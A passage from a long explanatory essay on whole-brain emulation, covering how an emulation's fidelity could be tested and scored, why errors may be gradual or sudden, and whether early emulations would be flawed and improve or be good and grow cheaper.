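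Where the tester measures the noise also matters. *Amplification of Trial-to-Trial Response Variability by Neurons in Visual Cortex* (Carandini, 2004) found that when an animal sees the same image repeatedly, a neuron's voltage varies little but its firing rate varies a lot, because the firing threshold magnifies small differences. A modeller who saw only the firing rates might allow far too much error in the voltages.

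A computer also has to generate noise. Randomness can help a neuron detect a faint signal, so an emulation without it might perceive less than the original brain did. Sandberg and Bostrom expect ordinary random-number software to be good enough.

### Testing the activity and testing the person

Linssen and Koene propose two kinds of test. One compares the simulated network's activity with that of real neurons, and the other gives the emulation tasks like those psychologists give people. The table shows examples of both.

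| Test | What the tester does | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Spike statistics | Compares firing rates and the intervals between spikes | Whether neurons are as active and as regular as they should be |
| Correlations and synchrony | Compares which neurons fire together, and in what patterns | Whether groups of neurons coordinate normally |
| Stimulation | Activates some neurons and records the others | Whether signals spread normally |
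| N-back | Shows a sequence of letters and asks for a response when one matches the letter N steps earlier | Working memory |
| Stroop | Asks for the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in green | Control of attention |
| Peg board | Times how quickly the emulation puts pegs into holes | Dexterity |
| Personal recall | Asks about events that the original person remembered | Individual memories |

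Testers need both kinds of test. Only tests of internal activity would expose a program that imitated someone's answers, like the language model trained on a diary. But scientists can't yet read the meaning of most spikes, so if the correlations between neurons were slightly wrong, a tester could not tell from the activity alone which ability or memory had suffered.

Testers must collect all their data on the original before the scan destroys the brain. Memory and skills are fairly easy to record, but recordings of single neurons in people cover only tiny areas. For most of the brain, testers could therefore only check whether the emulation's activity was normal for a human. Evidence that the emulation was a copy of one particular person would come almost entirely from behaviour.

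An emulation's builders should not see all the test data, because a good match to the data used to fit a model is only weak evidence that the model is accurate. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want to test models on recordings kept out of the fitting, on responses to deliberate disturbances, and on behaviour in a body. They report that the field has no standard criteria for fidelity yet.

Sandberg and Bostrom suggest checking the scanning stage separately. A program would generate simulated brain tissue, whose wiring is known exactly, and produce virtual slices of it. Researchers would then run their reconstruction software on the slices and count the connections it gets wrong. This would reveal errors that both people and software miss in real tissue, but only to the extent that the virtual slices have the same faults as real ones.

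#### Why there is no single score

Linssen and Koene doubt that anyone can reduce all these results to one generally accepted number. Nobody knows which tests are essential, which ones overlap, or what score would be good enough. An average can also hide a serious defect. An emulation that does slightly worse than the original on every test could have the same average as one that matches the original on everything except that it cannot recognise faces, even those of its own children.

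How much an error matters depends on what the emulation is for. *How good an emulation is required?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, opens with the question of whether it is better to emulate one person faithfully or ten people with occasional glitches, such as no longer enjoying music. One contributor replies that he would want a faithful copy of a dying wife, but that someone who wanted mass-produced servants would choose the ten. For dangerous work, he suggests letting emulations that pass the usual tests operate heavy machinery provisionally and comparing their accident rate with that of human operators.

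### Scoring an emulation against the person's own consistency

People do not answer the same questions in the same way every time, so it would be unfair to demand that an emulation match every answer. A tester can allow for this by dividing the emulation's agreement with the person by the person's agreement with themselves:

score = agreement between emulation and person ÷ agreement between the person's two attempts

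Suppose a volunteer answers a long questionnaire twice, two weeks apart, and gives the same answer to 90% of the questions. After the scan, the emulation's answers match 72% of the volunteer's. Its score is 0.72 ÷ 0.90 = 0.80.

People can be much less consistent than this. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) describes language-model simulations of real people, built from interviews and surveys. It also reports how often 200 of those people repeated their own answers after two weeks. They gave the same response to 80% of the questions in a general social survey and 58% of the items in a personality questionnaire, and they made the same choice in 53% of economic games. An emulation that matched 58% of someone's personality answers could therefore be as accurate as that person's own repeated answers.

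The simple ratio can still mislead, because strangers also agree on many things. Suppose that a typical person of the volunteer's age and background would match 65% of the volunteer's answers. The emulation's 72% is then only a little better. Measuring from the stranger's level gives

(0.72 − 0.65) ÷ (0.90 − 0.65) = 0.28

So the same emulation scores 0.80 for matching the volunteer's answers but only 0.28 for matching what sets the volunteer apart. The second score is better evidence of whether it is an individual emulation, because a species-generic one would score about zero on that measure.

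An emulation can also be too consistent. Suppose that every question has two possible answers and that all the questions are equally uncertain. If a volunteer's two attempts agree 90% of the time, the volunteer gives their usual answer about 95% of the time. An emulation that always gave the usual answer would match about 95% of the volunteer's answers and score 1.05, better than the volunteer. The interview-based language-model simulations were more consistent than the people they simulated. When run twice, they gave the same answer to 96% of the social survey questions, against 80% for the people. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the people had two weeks between their attempts, but a tester should still run an emulation several times to check that its answers vary about as much as the person's did.

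### Scale separation

Builders must decide which details to leave out long before they can give an emulation a memory test. They can safely leave out small-scale processes if the brain has scale separation. This usually requires the small processes to differ from the large ones by orders of magnitude in size, speed or energy, so that the large ones depend only on a summary of the small ones. In symbols, let X be the large-scale state of a system and y its small-scale details. The exact rule for the next state uses both:

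X(t+1) = F(X(t), y(t))

Scale separation holds if a modeller can replace F with a rule G that uses X alone:

X(t+1) = G(X(t)) + noise

The noise must be random enough for the modeller to imitate it without tracking y.

Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of a laser, whose light comes from huge numbers of atoms interacting with an electromagnetic field. A physicist can predict how the beam's main patterns grow and fade without following any individual atom. In a turbulent fluid, however, small eddies influence large ones and there is no clean gap in size between them, so an accurate prediction requires simulating the small eddies too. Sandberg and Bostrom say whole-brain emulation would be infeasible if the brain were like a turbulent fluid at every scale.

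They think the most useful gap might lie at the synapse, which would let a modeller replace a synapse's chemistry with a simple rule for how it passes on signals and changes strength. Another possible gap lies between individual molecules and their concentrations. But some parts of a synapse hold so few molecules that chance matters, and a chemical switch that would stay in one state in a larger volume can flip at random. A modeller would need to know how often such flips happen as well as the average concentration.

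A gap above the level of single neurons is less likely, though it would make emulation much cheaper. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks is achieved through anti-correlations* cites an experiment in which rodents could detect electrical stimulation of a single cortical neuron. A model that only tracked the average activity of groups of neurons could miss such an event. But the stimulation made the neuron fire a rapid burst, so the experiment doesn't show that individual spikes matter.

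#### What would show that it holds

Sandberg and Bostrom propose starting from a "gold standard" model with as much detail as possible. Researchers would build simpler versions, give all the models the same inputs, and look for where the results begin to differ noticeably. If replacing molecules with concentrations changed the network's behaviour no more than a new set of random numbers did, this would be good evidence for a gap at that scale.

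The most detailed model might lack something important, so researchers also have to check against real animals. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend collecting data on the wiring, molecules and activity of the same worm, fish or fly. Modellers could then leave out one kind of data at a time and see whether their predictions got worse. The tests should include unfamiliar conditions, such as drugs or lack of sleep, because a summary that works for an alert, healthy animal may fail in other states.

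#### The software-emulator analogy

Because of scale separation, a software emulator of an old games console usually needs to reproduce only what the processor does to the data in memory. But Sandberg and Bostrom point out that one emulator may need several levels of detail. For example, a programmer may have to simulate the electronics to reproduce a video effect made by analogue circuits.

The LessWrong discussion began with an article about how much processing power it takes to emulate the Super Nintendo console accurately. Less accurate emulators run nearly all games well and break only a few. One contributor doubts that rough emulation would work as well for brains, because engineers try to design chips in which stray physical effects don't matter, whereas evolution could use any effect that happened to help. An emulated brain might therefore not work at all until it includes most of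 the brain's low-level processes.

This is a serious objection, but it applies mainly to reliable effects. Brains could not easily have evolved to depend on a tiny effect that random molecular motion drowned out, because they have to work despite that noise. Neuropeptides have effects reliable enough for brains to use, and they have already caused problems for models of worms and flies.

Programmers who write console emulators can also run the same game on the original console as often as they like and compare the results, but nobody can return a living brain to an earlier state and run it again. Another contributor had spent three years making Linux programs work on a different type of processor. He found that hard even with the source code and two chips designed by people, so he expected uploading to be far harder than most of the forum's users believed.

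### Gradual or sudden failure

If fidelity falls gradually as builders remove detail, a cheap emulation would be a slightly worse copy. If it falls suddenly, an emulation might be almost perfect at one level of detail and useless just below it.

A contributor to the LessWrong discussion suggests that slight errors in each simulated interaction between neurons would have one of two results, with few cases in between. Either the errors would build up and make the emulation obviously inhuman within minutes, or the brain's negative feedback would suppress them and nobody could tell the emulation from the original. Another contributor replies that a flawed emulation might instead resemble a person who is drunk, tired or emotional. The first answers that drugs act on neurons that still follow their normal rules, whereas an error in an emulation could change those rules.

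Genetics gives some support to the idea that there is a wide range of cases between normal function and complete failure. Mutations in the gene SCN1A alter a type of sodium channel that helps neurons fire, so they change the rules by which neurons operate. Some carriers have seizures only during childhood fevers. Others have Dravet syndrome, with severe epilepsy and learning disability.

The argument also assumes that growing errors must show up in behaviour. In a chaotic brain, tiny differences always grow, but the activity can remain near the same attractors. An emulation may instead settle into slightly different attractors and stay there, in which case it could be stable and coherent but always a little more anxious than the original.

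Experiments on single neurons and small models show both gradual and sudden effects. Accuracy falls gradually when modellers merge a neuron's compartments. Linssen and Koene also describe how too long a time step makes simulated neurons fire together when they shouldn't, an error that fades as the step gets shorter. But *Multiple Spike Time Patterns Occur at Bifurcation Points of Membrane Potential Dynamics* reports sudden changes in living neurons injected with fluctuating currents. When the researchers varied the size and average level of the current, spike times typically changed very little until the input reached a critical point, called a bifurcation, and then they jumped. One shifted spike also altered the spikes that followed.

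Parameters can interact in a similar way. Sandberg and Bostrom cite experiments in which modellers adjusted simulated ion channels until a neuron fired as it should. Several combinations of values worked, but they lay in fairly isolated regions, so changing one value without adjusting the others could spoil a good model. Averaging the values from two healthy neurons might also give a combination that worked in neither.

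A mind depends on many circuits with different critical points. If those circuits failed one at a time as builders removed detail, overall fidelity would fall in many small steps, even if each ability disappeared suddenly. The exceptions are functions that everything else relies on, such as waking up or keeping excitation and inhibition in balance. Losing one of these would disrupt other abilities too, so an emulation stuck in a seizure couldn't be tested for memory.

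### Scattered and systematic errors

Living brains tolerate a lot of scattered damage. People lose roughly a tenth of the neurons in their cortex between early adulthood and old age, and most remain recognisably themselves. Yet a small change that affects every cell of one type can be disastrous. In most people with Dravet syndrome, a severe form of epilepsy, a mutation has damaged only one of the two copies of the gene SCN1A. A general anaesthetic such as propofol strengthens the brain's main inhibitory signal and leaves every connection in place, but the patient loses consciousness within about a minute.

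The number of cells an error affects is a poor guide to the harm it does. About 70,000 neurons, fewer than one in a million, produce a signalling chemical called orexin. People who lose most of these cells develop narcolepsy and can fall asleep without warning during the day.

Averaging explains much of the difference. If a neuron has N inputs of similar size and each is wrong by an independent random amount σ, the errors largely cancel:

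typical error in the average input = σ ÷ √N

With 10,000 synapses, random errors of 30% in their strengths change the average strength by only about 0.3%. If every synapse is 30% too strong, the errors don't cancel and the average is 30% too high. A test that compares each synapse's error with its random variation could miss this shared error, which may be smaller than the variation in one synapse but much larger than the variation in the average.

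Modelling errors tend to affect more of an emulation than scanning errors do. A missed synapse or a wrongly traced axon affects one place in one brain, while a wrong value for a cell type affects every cell of that type. The human brain has nearly 70 billion granule cells, which are small neurons in the cerebellum. If a modeller made granule cells slightly too excitable, every one of them would have the same error.

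#### Exceptions to the pattern

Some systematic changes do little harm. Linssen and Koene discuss a common variant of the gene COMT, which affects how quickly the brain's prefrontal cortex breaks down dopamine. People with different variants differ slightly in working memory, but none of them are considered brain-damaged. A fever causes a larger change. Ion channels typically open and close two to three times as fast for each 10 °C of warming, so a fever of 2 °C speeds them up by about 15 to 25%. Most adults can still think, though some young children have seizures. All the channels speed up together, which may preserve the balance between them, whereas an error in modelling one type of channel would upset it.

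Scattered errors can do harm too. Linssen and Koene warn that missed synapses could erase or distort memories, much as retrograde amnesia does. The damage would depend on how the brain stores the memory. If a scan missed 10% of synapses at random, a memory spread over thousands of synapses would become a little weaker, but one that required five particular synapses would survive only 59% of the time (0.9^5). Errors can also cluster. If a bad batch of stain ruined one region, the result might resemble a stroke more than ageing, and if software regularly lost the thinnest axons, it would harm the same types of cell throughout the brain.

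An emulation may tolerate less damage than a living brain. Ageing kills neurons slowly, and the surviving ones have years to adjust. An emulation would have all its scanning errors from the start, and it could adapt to them only if its builders had included the processes by which real neurons adjust.

An emulation with only scattered errors would probably be a healthy person with gaps in memory or skill. Systematic errors are more likely to cause seizures, an altered mood or a failure to wake up. A tester would easily notice seizures, but might mistake a mild change in mood for a natural reaction to being uploaded.

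### Slow drift in emulations that learn

An emulation that can learn could pass every test on its first day and still go wrong later, because a small error in its learning rule can build up. If the rule makes a group of synapses 0.1% too strong each day, they will be 3% too strong after a month and 44% too strong after a year. Random daily errors of the same size would mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 2% after a year.

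Living neurons have ways to limit drift in their activity. A neuron that fires too much for a long time tends to weaken all its excitatory inputs, which brings its activity back towards normal. An emulation that included this process could correct some drift, but the modeller would have to set the right target level of activity, because a wrong one would pull healthy neurons away from their normal behaviour.

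Omissions can also take time to matter. Sandberg and Bostrom think modellers could probably ignore the growth of new neurons, which takes more than a week, in an emulation that only had to run for a few days. Dendrites change shape over months, which is probably important for learning. Linssen and Koene raise the possibility that running for a long time at too low a fidelity could damage an emulation.

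One proposal is to give the first set of tests immediately after uploading. Losing a biological body could change someone's goals and personality, and early tests would help to separate those changes from faults in the copy. But drift takes time to appear, so testers would need to repeat the tests over months or years.

The original person would be dead, so researchers could no longer compare the emulation with them. They could instead start several copies from the same saved state and run some with a shorter time step or a more detailed learning rule. If those copies diverged from the rest more than identical copies diverge through random noise alone, the model's simplifications would be changing who the emulation became. At natural speed, a year of drift would take a year to observe. Restoring an old backup would undo the drift but also erase everything the emulation had learned since.

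## The case that early emulations would be imperfect and improve gradually

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, thinks the first human emulation would probably be a poor one. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he argues simply that builders would probably get an emulation to work imperfectly before they got it to work perfectly. The same could be said of almost any technology. For human emulation to follow the rising-fidelity path, four things have to be true:

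1. Builders have to guess many of the model's values at first.
2. An emulation built on those guesses works well enough for someone to want to run it.
3. Tests on the running emulation show what is wrong with it.
4. Some faults show up only in human emulations, so builders cannot remove them all by working on animals.

There is strong evidence that early emulations would rely on guesswork. The models of worms, flies and mice have all used borrowed, averaged or fitted values, and a human model would need many more. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom counted about 10 major neurotransmitters and over 200 neuromodulators, and cited an estimate that researchers would find around 50 more. They think an emulation probably has to include every form of neuromodulation, because it affects mood, consciousness, learning and perception. A modeller also has to know how strongly each chemical acts on each type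 of cell. Suppose an emulation needed only 100 such numbers, and its builders had an independent 98% chance of getting each one close enough. Their chance of getting all 100 close enough would be only 13%.

Tests have already exposed faults in animal models, such as the missing neuropeptides in the fly model by Shiu and colleagues. To test memory, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest training a snail or an insect before scanning it, then checking whether the emulation still gives the trained response. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes a plan to find the simplest set of neurons suitable for a first test, upload it, check that its memory survived, fix whatever went wrong and move on to larger systems. The plan was still only a proposal when participants voted it second prize, $2,000 towards writing a full experimental plan.

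A failed test doesn't always show why it failed. Randal Koene told the same workshop that builders would have to keep errors from accumulating and cope with an explosion in the number of possible combinations of values. With a human emulation, they also couldn't silence neurons one at a time in living copies of the original.

It is much less clear that human emulations would have faults that builders could not have fixed earlier in animal emulations. Bostrom thinks that, after the worm, emulating a mouse and then a human would mostly be a matter of scale. If so, builders would find most modelling faults in mice, and the first human emulation might be better than he expects. But some faults would be hard to notice in an animal. Researchers can test whether an emulated mouse remembers a maze, but they can't ask it whether a familiar smell still reminds it of anything.

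### What flawed emulations could do

Whether people would want to run a flawed emulation depends on what the flaws are. Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of emulation by how much of the original person survives.

| Kind of emulation | What it keeps | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| High-fidelity | The original's knowledge, skills, abilities and values | Nothing important |
| Distorted | The ability to do most of the same intellectual work | Normal human dispositions in some respects |
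| Generic | The ability to learn most of what a normal person can | The original's memories and skills |

Suppose the person being emulated was a tax lawyer. A high-fidelity emulation could take over her cases at once. A distorted one might draft contracts as well as she did but feel no loyalty to her clients, so it would be best suited to work that someone else could check. A generic emulation, which might also be distorted, would know no law. Bostrom compares it to an infant, and someone would have to raise it.

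Bringing it up would be slow and expensive. Twenty years at natural speed is about 175,000 hours, which would cost $3.5 billion at the earlier example's rate of $20,000 an hour. Its owners could spread that cost over thousands of copies, but they would still have to wait, and a better emulation might arrive in the meantime. Running it ten times as fast would cut the wait to two years, but it would then perceive its human parents and teachers as talking and moving at a tenth of normal speed.

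Employers would also know less about a generic emulation's character than about a copy of a lawyer with a long career. Eth (2017) places simulating a generic human brain somewhere between emulating a particular person and building "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows selected features of the brain's design.

#### Whether anyone would pay for them

Many flawed emulations might have no economic use. An employer gains from running one only if

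share of a normal hour's work it does × value of that hour > supervision cost + running cost

Suppose an hour of skilled work is worth $60. A good emulation that needs no supervision is worth running if computing costs less than $60 an hour. A flawed one that does half as much work and needs $20 of supervision an hour is worth running only if computing costs less than $10 an hour. Employers would therefore have a reason to use flawed emulations only if computing became very cheap before good emulations were available.

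For dangerous work, employers would also need evidence that an emulation was safe. In *How good an emulation is required?*, one contributor suggested letting emulations operate machinery provisionally, and imagined asphalt spreaders that have one serious accident per 10,000 hours with human operators. An emulation would have to work for about 30,000 hours without a serious accident to give 95% confidence that it was no worse than a human. At $20,000 an hour, that would cost $600 million.

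An emulation that could not learn would have even fewer uses. One that reproduced only the brain's fast electrical signals might behave normally for half a minute. Some critics of emulation research think it would be about as useful as a language model, and language models are already far cheaper to run.

Researchers have other reasons to run a flawed emulation. In the worked example, a thousand hours would cost $20 million, which a large research programme could afford. Sandberg and Bostrom expect early emulations to help show which of the brain's less understood processes matter, such as signals that spread through the fluid between cells. They also think there would be demand for emulated animals realistic enough to test medical ideas quickly and cheaply. Laboratories could therefore run flawed human emulations for years, even if the emulations never did paid work.

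### Partial emulations and the dispute over AI

Emulating part of a brain could also be useful long before anyone can emulate a whole one. Sandberg and Bostrom use "partial emulation" to mean a complete emulation of one neural system, such as the retina or a circuit in the visual cortex, made from a scan of a particular brain rather than from data about the species. They think the retina is a promising place to start because it is easy to reach, fairly well understood and not too complex. An emulated retina would also provide well-defined input for a model of the next stage of the visual system. Engineers could use partial results in pattern recognition, brain-computer interfaces and AI.

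Some people oppose emulation research altogether because it could be used in AI. They argue that some parts of the brain are much easier to scan and model than others, so builders will be able to emulate many parts before they can emulate a person. Any part that contributes a lot to human intelligence would be valuable to AI companies, which are better placed than neuroscientists to exploit it. The resulting AI would have some of the brain's abilities without human values. A project that got only part of the way would have made AI more dangerous without producing a human mind that could help to control it. Secrecy might not prevent this, because staff change jobs and just knowing that a method works helps rivals.

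Bostrom shares part of this worry. He expects emulation research to lead to neuromorphic AI before anyone has made even a distorted emulation of a person. He also thinks neuromorphic AI would probably be less safe than other kinds, since engineers could copy pieces of the brain without understanding how the result worked.

There is little direct evidence on whether the neuroscience behind emulation would speed up AI without making it safer, and Foresight Institute reports no consensus. Few ideas seem to have passed from neuroscience into AI so far, although critics can reply that neuroscience has not yet advanced far enough to offer much. The risk probably depends on the type of research. A wiring map doesn't show the rules by which neurons learn, so mapping may be less useful to AI companies than detailed models of learning.

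If partial emulations do speed up AI, AI systems could take the jobs that flawed human emulations might have done. Sandberg and Bostrom add that powerful AI could greatly accelerate neuroscience. Researchers might then correct their models quickly enough to make the flawed stage short.

### How builders could raise fidelity

Bostrom expects progress to speed up once the first human emulation works. Creating it would require huge advances in scanning and image interpretation, but improving it would mostly be a software problem. He expects progress to slow again after builders have made the easiest improvements. How much they could improve the copy itself would depend on what was wrong with it.

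#### Better models of cells

A better model of one cell type helps every emulation at once. If researchers discover that granule cells are less excitable than assumed, operators can correct all their emulations without scanning anyone again. But the correction cannot recover a synapse that the scan missed, or show how one person's granule cells differ from the average.

A correction can also make an emulation worse if its builders had adjusted other values to compensate for the error. In the earlier example of two neurons that excite each other, activity is multiplied by a × w on each round trip. Suppose the true values are a = 2 and w = 0.5, so activity stays level. A modeller who wrongly thinks a is 1.6 might raise w to 0.625 to get the same result. If someone later corrects a but not w, activity grows by 25% on each round trip and is more than nine times too high after ten. Builders would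 therefore have to refit and retest the rest of the model after each correction.

#### Stored images and new scans

Better software can find synapses in the stored images that earlier software missed. If it cut the share missed from 10% to 2%, the memory in the earlier example, which needed five particular synapses, would have a 90% chance of surviving instead of 59%. No other way of improving an emulation is as good at restoring the original person's memories, though this one cannot recover chemical details that the images didn't capture. Linssen and Koene point out that tracing software gains accuracy more slowly the longer it runs. An operator might therefore stop early to save money and finish when computing is cheaper.

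A new scanner can record details that an old one missed, but only in other people's brains. Those scans help the person scanned earlier only indirectly, by improving builders' guesses about synapses based on their shape.

Operators might have little reason to keep repairing the first emulation. Bostrom thinks the economy might need only a few scanned people, possibly just one, because copies of the same person can train for different jobs. If a later volunteer's emulation turned out much better, operators could switch to it, and the emulations in use would improve without any change to the first volunteer's.

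#### Fitting to recordings and behaviour

Builders can also adjust a model until it matches recordings of the person's brain and behaviour from before death. This works best for values that many cells share. Ten thousand yes-or-no answers contain at most 10,000 bits of information, which might be enough to set a few hundred shared values, such as how strongly serotonin affects each type of cell, but not the strengths of 10^14 separate synapses. If the scan lost someone's memory of a holiday, builders could train the emulation to answer questions about it correctly, but this would teach it facts rather than restore the memory.

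Training can also hide a wrong mechanism. Critics worry most about builders who use machine learning to fill in what they do not understand, because a rule that works well is easier to find than the one the brain uses. The emulation might behave like the original for half a minute, then slowly become less human as an artificial learning rule changed its synapses. Its builders might even think they had improved it, because it would do better on their tests. Linssen and Koene expect detailed models of the real mechanisms to cope better with situations they were not fitted to, but a model loses that advantage if training has replaced the real mechanism.

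Builders can reduce this danger by letting training change only values with a biological meaning, and only within the range that researchers have measured in real cells. If the best match requires far more of some ion channel than anyone has found in human tissue, another part of the model is probably wrong. Tests on data not used in training would catch other faults, though they might miss the slow drift that a wrong learning rule causes.

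#### The emulation's own learning

An emulation can overcome some faults by learning. Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of a scan that covers only the brain and so loses the learned control of movement stored in the person's spinal cord. Builders could attach a standard spinal cord, and the emulation might learn to use it. But this could take months, as rehabilitation does after a spinal injury, and the simulated body would be almost paralysed in the meantime. Six months at natural speed would cost about $88 million in the worked example, though every later copy could start from the recovered state. Scanning the person's own spinal cord would make more sense, because it has only about 13.5 million neurons and would add very little to the cost of scanning and running the emulation.

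Learning cannot bring back a forgotten event, and it works only if the emulation's learning rules are roughly right. The emulation also needs a reasonable body and surroundings while it recovers. Sandberg and Bostrom cite evidence that people deprived of normal sensation or movement develop intellectual and perceptual problems within a few days.

### Updating an emulation that has already lived

Apart from learning, these repairs are easiest before the emulation first wakes. After a year awake, its synapses hold that year's memories as well as what the scan recorded. If builders then find errors in the original reconstruction, they could start again from a corrected version, but that would create a second person with no memory of that year instead of helping the first.

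They could try to correct the existing emulation instead. For each synapse, one method would be

new strength = present strength + (corrected starting strength − old starting strength)

Suppose the first reconstruction gave a synapse a strength of 1.0, learning raised it to 1.2, and better software now shows that it should have started at 1.3. Adding the correction gives 1.5. Scaling the current strength in proportion gives 1.2 × 1.3 ÷ 1.0 = 1.56. The difference is small here, but scaling doesn't work for a synapse that the first reconstruction missed, because its old strength was zero. Addition restores the synapse but ignores how learning would have changed it while the emulation was running. Both methods also assume that a correct emulation would have learned the same things, even though it might have made different choices from the first day.

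Builders might try to replay the year from the corrected start. Sandberg and Bostrom note that recorded sensory signals would let researchers give different versions of an emulation exactly the same input. That would be useful for a short comparison. Over a year, though, the corrected emulation would turn its head at different moments and give different answers, so the recorded sights and sounds would no longer match its behavior. At natural speed, the replay would also take another year and cost $175 million in the worked example.

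Correcting a cell model is difficult because the emulation's learning during the year may have compensated for the old error, much as the modeller did by raising w. Removing the error would leave the compensation in place, and nobody would know which synapses had changed to compensate and which had changed to store a memory.

An emulation would be easier to update if it stored memories from before and after uploading separately, because builders could correct one set without disturbing the other. Robert McIntyre of Nectome, a brain-preservation company, discussed a possible distinction between the two kinds of memory at the Foresight Institute workshop. But storing them separately would make the emulation less like a brain. A person who hears that an old friend has divorced connects the news with what they already know about the friend.

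A cautious operator could introduce a correction gradually, giving the emulation time to adjust, and try it on a copy first, but the copy would suffer if the correction went badly. The emulation might also refuse the correction. For example, someone who has spent a contented year with a calmer temperament than the original's may not want the old anxiety back. Fidelity would therefore probably rise more from one emulation to the next than during any one emulation's life.

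### Whether to run impaired emulations at all

A careful programme might decide not to run any human emulation until it was confident that the emulation would work well. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* argues that people who create a being with human-like moral status would probably owe it more than they owe a human stranger, much as parents owe more to their child. It also advises against designing AIs whose moral status is unclear, and an impaired human emulation could easily be one. If it screamed, its makers might not know whether it was in pain or a faulty model was producing the behaviour without any experience.

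In *Ethics of Brain Emulations* (2014), Anders Sandberg recommends assuming that an emulation could have any mental property the original had, and treating it accordingly. Under this rule, researchers would have to give an emulated mouse the same care as a living one. He also points out that researchers could block an emulation's pain more precisely than any drug, but only if they understood how the brain produces pain.

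Researchers could also limit the harm by testing separate circuits, or by running a whole brain for only a fraction of a second. If an emulation seemed to be in distress, they could pause it and save its state until someone knew how to help. With 10^14 synapses, that state would take up about 800 terabytes, which would cost less than $10,000 to store at the disk prices that Collins and colleagues give. But researchers would have to notice the distress, and someone would later have to pay for the repair.

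These ethical precautions would make impaired human emulations fewer and shorter-lived, but some would probably still exist. Researchers cannot test sleep, mood or lasting memory in a fraction of a second. Work on animals would help, but at some point researchers would have to run a human emulation for days or months without knowing whether it would stay well.

Dying people with no other hope of survival might volunteer for a flawed emulation, but they could instead have their brains preserved, then scanned once both scanners and models had improved. The main risk of waiting is that the organisation storing the brain might fail, so a flawed early emulation would be a poor choice for someone who trusted that organisation to last.

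Governments could also restrict the release of poor copies. Linssen and Koene call for legal and ethical standards for fidelity, with a recommended minimum set of tests. If regulators made those tests a condition of release, fidelity might rise slowly inside laboratories while the public saw only good emulations. Such limits might not last. Bostrom thinks early restraint in using emulations for work could give way as competition grew and the disadvantages of holding back became clear. But competitors would break the rules to use a flawed emulation only if it could do valuable work.

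## The case that fidelity would stay constant while cost falls

The case for constant fidelity is that a human emulation with too little detail would fail outright, perhaps in a seizure or a coma. Flawed emulations would therefore never become common, and the first one to work would already be a good copy. That first emulation would also contain more detail than it needed, because nobody would yet know what to leave out. Most later progress would come from making the same copy cheaper.

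### Why the first working emulation might be a good one

Hanson has long expected a sharp line between failure and success. In a 1994 essay in Extropy, he argues that if builders have a "good enough" model of each small unit of the brain, the whole model should behave much like the original, even if it doesn't reproduce every detail. He thinks such unit models must exist because physics and biochemistry are finite and local, and because brain states are stable against small disturbances. He expects proto-uploads, the models that fall just short, to go mad. He expects uploads to become common only once they can do productive work and investors start paying to create them.

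Hanson's early uploads are handicapped by their bodies rather than their minds. He suggests that even with crude artificial fingers, eyes and ears, they could write novels or do mathematics, and that they could enter other trades as their bodies improved.

The stability argument doesn't quite establish a sharp line, though, because a brain can also be stable in a slightly abnormal state. Antidepressants can change how people process emotions, and benzodiazepines make it harder to form new memories, yet most people who take them remain coherent. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for how its synapses change might resemble someone on long-term medication.

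Hanson also compares emulation to artificial organs. He told the science writer John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that engineers have built working replacements for many body parts, including some that exchange signals with the brain. But the history of those devices fits the rising-fidelity path better. Early cochlear implants had a single electrode and gave deaf people little more than the rhythm of speech, but people used them because some hearing was better than none. The comparison is limited because a poor implant leaves the rest of the patient healthy, whereas a fault in an emulated brain could affect everything the emulation does.

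Builders might also get through the flawed stage on animals, before they emulate a human. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap moves from an insect or snail to a mouse or rat, then to a larger mammal, and finally to a person. The larger mammal is partly meant to show how well individuality, memory and skills survive, and to reveal safety problems. Sandberg and Bostrom say it should be possible to recognise a familiar animal in its emulation. If builders waited to scan a person until a dog's owner could pick out her own dog from several emulated ones, they would make many of their worst mistakes on dogs.

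### Why it might contain too much detail

The main support for the second half of the argument is the roadmap's remark that early emulations may need more detail than later ones, because builders will lack the test systems to find out which details are necessary. Sandberg and Bostrom offer no evidence for this, but the reasoning is sensible. Including an unnecessary process wastes computing power, but leaving out a necessary one might stop the emulation from working at all, so builders with enough computing power would include anything they suspected might matter.

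Two participants in the 2007 workshop poll expected an extreme version of this, in which the first emulations would model protein complexes (levels 8 and 9) but most of a mature emulation would not. Most participants chose levels 4 to 6. The roadmap's acknowledgements name only 13 participants, including Hanson, so the poll records a few informed guesses.

John Fiala, one of the participants, thought an emulation would need at least level 4 to capture what is specific to one person's brain. But he thought it would probably need level 6 or deeper to capture everything that ion channels, chemical messengers inside cells, changes in proteins and the randomness of synapses contribute to the brain's computation. If he is right, the deep detail is mostly what any human brain needs to work, and much of what makes someone an individual is in coarser features such as the wiring. A model detailed enough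 to work would then be more than detailed enough to capture what is specific to a particular person, so the first working emulation should also be a good copy, provided the scan was good. Other participants partly disagreed and thought individual properties would need at least level 5.

A small amount of deep detail can account for most of the computation an emulation needs. By the roadmap's figures, a whole brain needs 10^22 FLOPS at level 5 and 10^27 at level 8. Suppose builders modelled nearly all of the brain at level 5 but used level 8 for one part in 100,000, perhaps a few chemical switches in certain synapses. That part would need another 10^22 FLOPS, doubling the total. If someone later showed that a simple rule could replace those switches, the emulation would need half as much computation, with the rest of the brain modelled as before.

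### How the price would fall

#### Cheaper computers

Operators can move an emulation to cheaper hardware without changing the emulation. They can also simplify the model, and one way to value a simplification is by how long they would otherwise wait for cheaper hardware to give the same saving.

Take the step from level 5 to level 4, from a compartment model to a spiking model. The roadmap's figures fall from 10^22 to 10^18 FLOPS, a factor of 10^4. If the price of arithmetic halves every h years, then

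years of waiting = h × log2(10,000) ≈ 13.3 × h

| Trend | Halving time | Years to a 10,000-fold saving |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputers, as the roadmap projected in 2008 | 1.05 years | 14 |
| Ordinary computers, as the roadmap projected in 2008 | 1.95 years | 26 |
| Leading hardware over the past two decades, with peak speed tripling every two years | 1.26 years | 17 |
| A slower trend, for comparison | 2.5 years | 33 |

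The third row describes speed rather than price. Leading machines have also become more expensive, so a buyer with a fixed budget would probably wait longer than 17 years. Since 2008, prices have stayed closer to the slower of the roadmap's two trends, so 26 years is the better guess.

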